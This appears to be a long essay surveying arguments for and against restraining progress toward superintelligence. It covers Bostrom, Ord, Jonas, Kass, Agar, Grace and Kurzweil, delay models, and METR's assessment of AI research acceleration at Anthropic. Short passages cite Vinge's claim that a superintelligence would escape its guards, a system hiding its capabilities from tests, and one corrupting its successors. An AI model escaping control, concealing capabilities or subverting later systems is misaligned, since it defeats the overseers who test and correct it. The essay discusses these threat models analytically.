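Ord's reasons for caution don't depend on disaster being nearly certain or on growth approaching a singularity. He worries that safety work would fall behind. AI could help with safety research too, but it's harder to speed up a company's deliberations or a society's understanding of what is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that institutions change slowly, since this delays AI's effects on the economy. But this slowness is a disadvantage for safety, because regulators are slow too.

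If research went ten times faster and a company still released a new model every six months, each release would contain five years of progress at the old pace. Much more powerful systems would then arrive before society could learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A six-month lead over a rival would also be equivalent to a five-year lead at the old pace, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

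Speed would also make it harder to stop a system with bad aims from corrupting its successors, as Ord fears. Engineers could inspect each new design, but they would have less time to do it and might have to rely on AI.

Large jumps would provide the clean break that Kraus says is missing from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But if AI speeds up research only slightly, most of Ord's reasons become much weaker.

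### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Joy's fear of destruction that requires only knowledge is one case of a more general idea in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

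Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

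Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve their most serious shared problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

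Technologies other than easily made weapons could also be black balls. A new weapon might strongly favour whichever country strikes first. Billions of people might profit from an activity that does only a little harm each time but adds up to a catastrophe, as could happen if global warming were much worse than it is. Or a technology might carry a risk that its inventors miss. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one ingredient.

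Competition can make even a known risk hard to avoid. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the makers of the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, fearing that Germany would. An AI company that believes the race is dangerous, but expects its rivals to continue, is in a similar position.

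Beyond AI, the hypothesis implies that general protection from dangerous technologies would require much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom rejects giving up technology in general, because this would mean ending almost all invention everywhere, which he would count as a catastrophe in itself. Discouraging particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, can make sense, but it can't protect people from dangers they fail to foresee. In his most extreme example of such policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for signs that someone is preparing an attack. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

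Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect a despot from rebellion or make a bad ideology permanent, and he doesn't claim they would be worth having. Someone who accepts the hypothesis might want a more powerful government rather than slower research. The surveillance he describes also depends on capable AI, so halting AI research completely might rule out one defence against other dangerous technologies.

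### Forms of restraint

Some forms of restraint need much stronger assumptions than others.

| Form of restraint | What people would do | What has to be true for it to make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Give up a line of research altogether | No foreseeable safety work would make it acceptable, and people can separate it from research they want to keep |
| Moratorium | Stop until they have met stated conditions | Continuing until a clear warning appears is too dangerous, and the time gained would help |
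| Conditional pause | Continue, but stop if tests show a set level of danger | Tests reveal the danger while people can still act |
| Pacing | Continue more slowly | Safety work and institutions can catch up if they have more time |
| Protective technologies first | Speed up defences and slow down the technologies they guard against | People can tell the two apart and influence which arrives first |

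Relinquishment is the most demanding form of restraint. Joy had to argue that defences would fail before he could recommend it, because a reliable defence would let people keep the technology's benefits.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Their proposal is closest to a moratorium, but it could last a very long time, since they think present knowledge falls far short of what safety would require. It depends heavily on the claim that a superintelligence would arrive too quickly for people to correct mistakes. If tests could reveal the danger in time, a conditional pause would be enough and much less burdensome. Supporters of conditional pauses are relying on those tests, which would fail if a system jumped past the danger level between tests or hid what it could do.

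A speed limit of the kind Ord mentions would cap the monthly increase in AI capability. Such a limit could make sense even to someone who thinks a hostile superintelligence is unlikely, because regulators and safety researchers would still need time to respond to other harms. But if nobody can learn to control a superintelligence, approaching it slowly only postpones the disaster.

Bostrom calls the policy of putting protective technologies first "differential technological development". It can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order matters. A system for detecting outbreaks is most useful if it exists before someone can design a plague. For AI, this would mean finding ways to check a model's goals before building models too capable to contain. But the distinction between protective and dangerous work isn't always clear. An AI system good at finding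 flaws in other AI systems might also be good at making them more capable, much as Joy feared that Drexler's shield could become a weapon.

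## The view that some powers over human nature should not be sought

Joy, Yudkowsky and Ord favour restraint because something might go wrong. Other writers argue that even if nobody died in a Singularity and every machine did what its makers intended, people might lose something they have good reason to keep.

Most arguments for this view come from the debate over cloning and genetic enhancement. That debate bears on the Singularity because Vinge counted biological improvement of the brain as one route to it, and Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) calls the two sides transhumanists and bioconservatives. Transhumanists want enhancement to be widely available, and want people to choose whether to use it for themselves and, normally, for their future children. Bioconservatives, among whom Bostrom counts Leon Kass, Francis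 Fukuyama and Bill McKibben, generally oppose using technology to change human nature.

### Jonas and the weight of fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the most general version of the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought earlier ethics had dealt mainly with effects on people nearby and already alive, whereas modern technology can change the lives of people who don't exist yet and can't object. He therefore proposed a duty to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". This duty requires more than survival. People would violate it if they left humanity's descendants comfortable but no longer able to take responsibility for anything.

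Jonas also held that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the gloomy ones. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can withstand many mistakes, but technology moves in large steps that leave less time to correct them. He thought nobody may gamble with what belongs to others, least of all with the existence or nature of humanity as a whole. In his view, a leader may risk everything to prevent total ruin, but not to improve a tolerable life. Jonas would have refused a 99% chance of a wonderful future if it carried a 1% chance of losing humanity, though someone who simply weighed harms and benefits might accept it.

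An obvious objection to Jonas's rule is that people can also fear the effects of restraint, since patients will die of diseases that more advanced technology could have cured. The rule can still be defended, because those deaths, terrible as they are, do not put all of humanity at stake. But it then applies only where "genuine human life" is in danger, which someone has to define. Jonas thought fear could help with this too, because people often learn what they value by imagining its loss.

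### Kass on repugnance

Kass, a physician and bioethicist, trusted another emotion, repugnance. In 1997, shortly after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, he called for a ban on human cloning, and he expanded the argument in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998). In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He thinks the horror people feel at incest between a father and a consenting daughter, or at eating human flesh, is no less trustworthy if nobody can fully justify it.

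Kass admitted that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now accept some things that once revolted them. He also objected that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of a life already lived, and that cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. In testimony to Congress that included his essay *Preventing a Brave New World*, he said that a ban would give people some control, for the first time, over the powers that threaten a "post-human" future. Cloning mattered to him partly as a test of whether people could refuse such a power at all.

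The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answered Kass in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that disgust expresses people's fear of contamination and of their own animal bodies, whereas anger usually involves a claim of wrongdoing that others can check. Majorities have felt disgust at Jews, gay men and people of lower castes, and have used it to justify mistreating them.

Her reply is convincing, because people have so often felt disgust at others who were harmless that the feeling can't settle a moral question. Kass's record supports her. He argued against in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s, but millions of healthy children have since been born through it, and few people now find it repugnant. Disgust may still be a reason to look for an argument. It is even less useful as a guide to AI, since hardly anyone recoils from a data centre as they might from a cloned child.

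### Designing children

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas feared that a genetically designed child would not see herself as the author of her own life or as the equal of the people who designed her. If parents who want a musician send their daughter to lessons, she can argue with them as a teenager and quit. If they choose her genes for that purpose, they make the decision alone, before she exists, and she cannot undo it. Habermas accepted genetic treatment of serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed.

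Nobody chooses their genes, so it isn't clear that a designed child would be less free than others. Habermas could answer that a designed child's genes, unlike those set by chance, reflect her parents' plans for her. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), the philosopher Nicholas Agar offered a way to limit this problem. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), he defended enhancements that enrich a child's possible life plans and opposed those that constrain them. A better memory would help a musician or an engineer, but a body built for one sport might push a child towards that sport. Habermas's argument is therefore stronger against narrow designs than against general improvements.

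In *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004), the political philosopher Michael Sandel objected to what enhancement does to the people who choose it. He criticized the desire for mastery over nature, including human nature. He thought that people should regard their talents partly as gifts, and that parents should stay open to children they did not choose or plan. Once parents can select a trait, others can blame them for failing to select it. Sandel also feared that enhancement would weaken solidarity, because people help the unlucky partly out of knowing that their own success owes much to luck. They might become less generous if they thought that everyone's abilities had been chosen.

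These losses are real, but they don't determine which gifts to refuse, since cancer is also something people receive without choosing it. Sandel supports medicine because it restores normal health, but then the idea of normal health sets the limit, rather than gratitude for what is given. His argument also applies awkwardly to a Singularity. A machine that makes every later invention would satisfy the desire for mastery better than anything else could, yet people might control less than before because they would leave the decisions to the machine.

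### Human nature and equal rights

Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. He thought that, apart from accidental traits such as skin colour, class and beauty, people share an essential quality that entitles everyone to equal respect. He called this quality "Factor X" and identified it with the combination of abilities and emotions typical of the species, rather than with reason, language or any other single ability. He feared that if biotechnology gave some people a different combination, they would no longer have a basis for treating everyone else as equals.

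Fukuyama gives no test for how much of the combination has to survive, so it is hard to know which changes are dangerous. The combination is also an uncertain basis for the rights of people who already lack part of it, such as newborn babies.

Bostrom replies that people can extend dignity to posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond those of present humans. First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”* quotes him as writing that dignity lies in what beings are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". He thinks recognising this would remove a double standard. Many societies once reserved full rights for men of a particular class or race, and extending those rights did not destroy the dignity of the people who already had them. Equal rights have never required equal talent, so a physicist gets the same single vote as everyone else.

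Bostrom has also argued that enhancement could increase dignity in another sense, as a quality people may have more or less of. He took this sense of dignity from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he ignores many passages in which Kolnai warned against the sort of posthuman world Bostrom imagines.

Bostrom has the stronger argument about equal rights in principle, but Fukuyama also feared what would happen in practice. Ordinary people may not get equal respect from far more powerful beings, even if they deserve it.

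### Dignity as a gift

Catholic leaders have applied a similar concern to AI. Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. According to *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence* (Cakirtekin, 2026), he wrote that humanity, "in all its grandeur and woundedness", must never be replaced or surpassed. Presenting the text in Rome, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernandez (2026) stressed that Leo calls humanity magnificent while acknowledging its terrible capacity for evil. Leo wants to "disarm" AI, meaning he wants to prevent it from dominating people. He insists that the Church does not oppose technological progress, according to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*.

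The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, sets out the theology behind this position in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It holds that human dignity is a gift from God that nobody builds or earns. It treats transhumanism as the hope of using technology to escape ageing and even death, and posthumanism as the denial that any human form is worth preserving. The commission accepts that people naturally want to go beyond themselves, but distinguishes this from replacing or suppressing what is human. It thinks artificial general intelligence, which could take over all the work of the human intellect, is still far off, but that people sometimes pursue it without enough caution. It regards knowledge without a body, relationships or moral sense as a threat to humanity's true good.

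The commission makes dignity depend on where it comes from, which Bostrom says is irrelevant. People who don't believe in God will need another reason to accept the commission's conclusion. Even for believers, it isn't obvious that God could not give the same dignity to a posthuman. The commission therefore has a clearer case against replacing people than against improving them.

Some Christians welcome part of the transhumanist hope. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to Leo, takes up the encyclical's question of what these technologies will do for the worst-off. Woloschak, in *Orthodoxy, Magnifica Humanitas, and transhumanism*, compares Leo's account of becoming more than human with the Orthodox idea of theosis, in which people come to share in God's life. Both depend on grace rather than engineering, so a believer can want to surpass present humanity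 and still reject the Singularity as a way to do it.

### McKibben and Agar on the Singularity

In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben extended the case against genetic enhancement to nanotechnology and advanced robots. He described running a marathon, which mattered to him because it was hard and he wasn't especially fast. If parents could buy endurance for their children, he thought, finishing a race would reflect the purchase more than the runner. Parents would also face an arms race, since each year's improvements would make the previous year's children seem outdated. McKibben concluded that people in rich countries already had enough power over nature to live good lives, and that removing every remaining limit would take away much of what makes effort worthwhile.

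Agar replied early on that enhanced people would find meaning in harder projects and more complex art. People still enjoy chess decades after computers became better at it, which gives his reply some support. But chess players don't need to be useful to enjoy the game, while a medical researcher whose machine made every discovery first would lose the meaning that comes from being useful, even if patients were much better off.

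Agar worried more about changes on the scale that Kurzweil and Bostrom had in mind. In *Humanity's End* (Agar, 2010), he accepted moderate enhancement, which stays within the abilities of the best-functioning humans, but rejected radical enhancement, which goes far beyond them. As Bronstein describes it, Agar's case rests mainly on species-relative value. Human relationships, art and even morality are valuable from a human point of view, and there is no evidence that posthumans would care about any of them. Bostrom expected posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics. Agar doubted this, and Bronstein agrees, noting that chimpanzees enjoy picking lice out of one another's hair but few people take much pleasure in it.

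Agar expected critics to accuse him of prejudice in favour of his own species. He replied that racism and sexism harm people who exist, whereas preferring not to create posthumans harms nobody, since posthumans are only possible beings. This is a good answer before any posthumans exist, but it would not justify mistreating them afterwards.

He also thought posthumans might treat ordinary people much as people treat chimpanzees. Someone who could live for thousands of years might see good reason to test risky treatments on those with only decades to lose. The sociologist James Hughes hoped that humans, chimpanzees and posthumans would all share common rights. Agar pointed out that nobody has explained how they would agree on this, and chimpanzees have few protections today. Bronstein adds that much of the world's population would have no choice but to remain unenhanced, because people who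 can't get malaria treatment won't be able to afford immortality.

Agar's most direct answer to Kurzweil concerned uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. If Searle is right that running a program does not produce understanding, the copy may have no experiences, and a person who destroys her brain to make it has simply died. Agar compared the decision to a bet. Let $p$ be the chance that uploading kills her, $L$ the value of the life she would lose, and $G$ the extra value of life as an upload. The bet is worth taking only if

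$$(1-p)G > pL$$

With a 10% chance of death, $G$ has to be more than a ninth of $L$. Agar thought the gain would be fairly small, because a society able to upload minds could probably also extend and improve biological lives. Kurzweil could reply that an upload might gain far more. The bet also doesn't apply to a Singularity in which machines improve themselves and people keep their brains.

More broadly, Agar demanded that supporters of radical enhancement show how they would make good outcomes very likely, not merely possible. He thought accusing critics of status quo bias was a lazy way to avoid doing this.

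### The reversal test

Toby Ord and Bostrom made that accusation years before Ord wrote about intelligence explosions. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) begins with evidence that people often prefer an option merely because they already have it. In one survey, Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with unreliable service, chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with reliable service and 58% of those with unreliable service preferred what they already had. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other had.

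Bostrom and Ord suspected that this bias explained much of the opposition to genetic enhancement. To check, they asked whether it would be good to lower human intelligence by some safe method. Most people who think that raising it would make the world worse will also say that lowering it would. Let $V(x)$ be how well things go when average intelligence is $x$, and let $x_0$ be its present level. They are then claiming that, for a change of size $d$,

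$$V(x_0+d) < V(x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad V(x_0-d) < V(x_0)$$

This view implies that human intelligence is already at or near its best level, so that raising or lowering it would make things worse. Evolution did not select for a good society, so it would be a surprising coincidence if it had produced exactly the best level of intelligence for one. Bostrom and Ord conclude, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, that people who hold this view have to give a good reason for it.

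The test works well against the common objection that if every child became more intelligent, nobody would benefit, because nobody would get ahead of anyone else. The bioethicist Søren Holm, for example, asked what status Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. By the same reasoning, an equal loss of intelligence for everyone would do no harm, and hardly anyone believes that. Intelligence must therefore be useful for something besides competition, such as curing diseases.

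A critic can still meet the challenge by arguing that changing levels would be too disruptive even if the new level would be better, just as a country might not switch to driving on the other side of the road. Bostrom and Ord answered this with a second test. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors cancel the effect with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise unless doctors reverse the therapy. Someone who would let it rise can't easily claim that the change itself is too disruptive. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed one way of meeting the challenge, and that the test applies to fewer cases than they thought.

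The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Few parents, for example, would swap their child for a more gifted one. Agar's attachment to human life is similar, and a person can share it without believing that human intelligence is at a peak.

Bostrom and Ord limited their test to consequences, so Habermas and Sandel can still object to the act of designing a person or to the attitude behind it. Someone can also consistently think that ten more IQ points would improve the world and that a millionfold increase would ruin it, because the best level could lie anywhere in between. The test therefore gives little support to a Singularity, and it does not undermine Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement.

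## The view that restraint is futile or harmful

Joy, Yudkowsky and Agar assume that people could refuse to pursue a Singularity and would be better off if they did. Their opponents deny one or both claims. Some think competition makes the Singularity unstoppable. Others think slowing AI would cause deaths, weaken the people who might defend against AI, or give too much power to whoever enforced the rules.

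### Competition and inevitability

In 1993 Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen, in which case he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate its design. But he argued that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbade such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first.

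Vinge also doubted that people could keep a superintelligence under control. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time and would find a way to escape. Developers could build rules into it instead, but he thought any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than an unrestricted version, so competition would favour the more dangerous one.

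Vinge's argument requires only that each company want a slightly better product than its rivals and each army a slightly better weapon, so a Singularity could come even if no one wanted it. But he treats competitive advantage as if it always outweighed everything else, and countries have held back from some valuable technologies, such as human cloning. His claim that the Singularity is inevitable also leaves open when and how it will come, and everything he wrote about inevitability is consistent with a delay of 20 years. He compared people to someone who starts an avalanche and has some freedom to choose the initial conditions.

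Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without examining it. In her caricature, they spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, give up, and then reject slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace wasn't sure whether anyone should try to slow AI, but she thought the first guess should be "probably".

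She thinks economic forces are weaker than believers in inevitability assume. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples show that a very valuable technology can go undeveloped for years. They are weaker evidence that the same could happen with AI, because neither technology had nearly as much money behind it or as many companies competing to develop it.

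Grace also criticises the habit of treating any pressure as infinitely strong, which leads people to dismiss a delay because it can't last forever, or a regulation because it won't stop every dangerous project. A five-year delay would still be very valuable if safety researchers needed four more years.

### When a race is not worth winning

Grace doubts that AI development is an arms race, as people often call it. In her simplest example, two players each have ten units of wealth. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. The table gives one player's average result.

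| What the players do | No risk | 50% risk of destruction | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

At a 50% risk, each player does best to hold back if the other holds back and to build if the other builds. With these numbers, a player should always build if the risk is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%.

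Grace made up the stakes, and changing them can change a player's best choice. If destruction cost each player 1,000 units rather than 10, a player whose rival held back should also hold back unless the risk was below about 0.9%. But a player certain that the rival would build should still build at any risk below 90%, because in this model the rival has already exposed them both to the danger. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether each side can trust the other to stop.

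The simple model also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, whereas a real competitor might cause everyone to spend less time on safety. In another of Grace's models, players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. A player's best choice is still to put all their effort into safety, even though this leaves them no chance of finishing first, because half the benefit of their safety work carries over to the rival's system. Grace claims only that her models are better than the intuition that a race always has to be run, not that they are good.

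Restraint remains difficult because companies disagree about the risk. Grace points out that people everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody would gain from eating it. If everyone thought superintelligence would almost certainly kill them, avoiding it might be nearly as easy. But a company that puts the risk at 1% may think superintelligence is worth racing to build, even though its critics consider the race mutual suicide.

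### Kurzweil's answer to Joy

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) shared many of Joy's fears but objected to giving up whole fields of research. Many groups work on nanotechnology, for example, and for different reasons, so a government could not close it down like a single project. Kurzweil saw it as the inevitable result of making parts smaller in every branch of technology. He expected a ban to drive the research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. People who obeyed the ban would then know too little to defend against them.

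A government could try to prevent this by enforcing the ban more strictly. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, observed that countries had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are relatively easy to detect. It concluded that coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil later argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on every front.

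Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that researchers should not develop machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another proposal would have required such machines to get their copying instructions from a secure central server, so that they could not spread without permission. In a letter included in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil said that narrow limits would not solve the problem alone but would give people more time to develop defences. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so his alternative would have reduced privacy to some extent too.

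Kurzweil was reassured by how well people had controlled computer viruses. Many had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences improved, and he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and communication links. He added that people would respond far more strongly to a lethal threat. But defenders learned to stop viruses by surviving thousands of them. The comparison offers little reassurance if the first serious failure could be fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear it would be with superintelligence.

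His warning about underground research is convincing for pathogens, which someone could make in a small laboratory. It applies less well to frontier AI, which requires many chips, although better algorithms could reduce that number.

Joy and Kurzweil both favoured giving up some research but disagreed about how much. For AI, that disagreement comes down to whether people can separate the work that leads to superintelligence from the rest. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission would be narrow, but a ban on any research that might make AI much more capable could cover a large part of computer science.

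### The cost of waiting

Bostrom has written influential arguments both for and against delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that each second of delay in spreading civilisation to other stars loses trillions of possible lives. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might infer that technology should advance as fast as it can. Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years and a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would lose. If a good future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay.

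This argument gives enormous weight to people who may never exist. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* criticises those who use it to oppose faster AI for abandoning the standard tools for assessing other policies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers a different calculation for someone who cares mainly about people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure the diseases, including ageing, that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

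Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone's chance of dying in a given year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy, compared with never launching, if the risk $x$ satisfies

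$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

But people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $k$ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

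$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, so $k$ is about 0.105. In the first year, waiting reduces the risk by 5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die in that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, another year of safety work achieves less, and each person who dies while waiting loses a better chance of a long life. The gain from waiting equals the loss when the risk reaches about 19%, after 9.4 years. By then about a fifth of the original population has died. Even so, average life expectancy, counted from the start, is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

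*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many other combinations, including these:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

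In the model, launching as soon as possible isn't always best. People who put the risk at 50% and expect moderate safety progress should want to wait 9.4 years, even if they care only about those now alive. If safety research achieves almost nothing, however, the same people should launch at once, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell. In the first case, the delay rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the year before, but falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

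Counting future generations changes the result more. If the aim is to maximise the chance that civilisation survives, and it has a 0.1% chance each year of ending for some reason other than AI, the best delay is about 38 years with the same starting risk and safety progress. Bostrom's two papers therefore don't contradict each other, since the later one deliberately leaves out the possible people who count for most in the earlier one.

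In a more complex version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers build a superintelligence and before they release it, because they can study the actual system. In one scenario, where such a system is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It would be bad advice if the system were too dangerous to study, or if its owners were too afraid of competitors to leave it unused. The safety tests in his model are also quite weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each test four times out of five.

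In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects the paper as a defence of faster AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model implies that older people should usually want an earlier launch than younger people, because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom's reaction shows that they may not want this if they think the launch is likely to fail.

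In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expects people to quote the calculation in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, says he doesn't think the interests of existing people are the only correct standard, but that it is worth finding out what that standard implies. This is a reasonable defence, and it means nobody should treat the 97% limit as a risk that governments may impose on their citizens, many of whom would refuse the surgery.

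### Who would gain power

Bostrom also thinks that an attempt to pause AI could do more harm than the delay alone would. If people paused too early, they might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when pausing would help more. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI would jump ahead when it ended. Many of his other worries are about power and depend on who does the pausing.

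| Who stops | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company, alone | Nobody has to enforce it, and it ends when a rival catches up | The lead may last only a few months |
| One government | It can bind every company in the country | A military exemption could move AI into secret programmes and make a coup easier |
| Many governments, by treaty | Fewer places remain where the work can continue | Strong enforcement could lead to a permanent ban or a totalitarian system, and weak enforcement could leave the field to states that cheat |

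Restraint could also protect today's leading companies from competition. If the law allowed only developers with large safety departments to train frontier models, existing leaders could afford to comply but many newcomers could not. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would concentrate control even more, because people would have to rent access from a few suppliers. These are good reasons to check who benefits from a rule, but they don't show that the rule is unnecessary. Strict airline safety standards may prevent crashes even if an established airline welcomes them because they keep out cheap competitors.

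Some of these objections conflict. A company that supports restraint to hold back its rivals must expect the rules to bind them. If the rules would bind only those who choose to comply, supporting them would be a poor way to gain an advantage. Each objection could be true of different rivals, since a national law might hold back a small American developer and have no effect on a Chinese one. But the remedies conflict, because a treaty strict enough to stop foreign competitors would need more centralised control, which people worried about concentrated power want to avoid.

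In response to the fear of losing to another country, Grace argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She thinks people too often ask only what their own side can do and assume the other side can't be persuaded. Countries with very different cultures have also adopted similar limits on some technologies without first agreeing to a treaty. Her argument is less persuasive for a government that values military superiority above safety, or that suspects its rival of continuing in secret.

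*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarizes Ord's view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He argues that more capable systems would make the danger visible, and that people who dismiss the possibility of an agreement wrongly assume the danger will stay abstract and controversial. He expects an immediate agreement on recursive self-improvement to be harder to reach. His hope depends on fairly gradual progress, because a sudden acceleration would make even a small lead more valuable and leave the two countries less time to negotiate.

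## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, governments and safety researchers have less time than they otherwise would. Outsiders have found it hard to judge whether this is happening, because most of the research takes place inside companies that publish little about it. In autumn 2026, one of those companies let a group of outsiders look at its research.

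### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff examined the company's records of compute, staffing, AI use and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

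The main measure was a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic keeps its own. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

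The confidence interval overstates the certainty of the result because it accounts for noise in the data but not for the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, close to no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a lower estimate of 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

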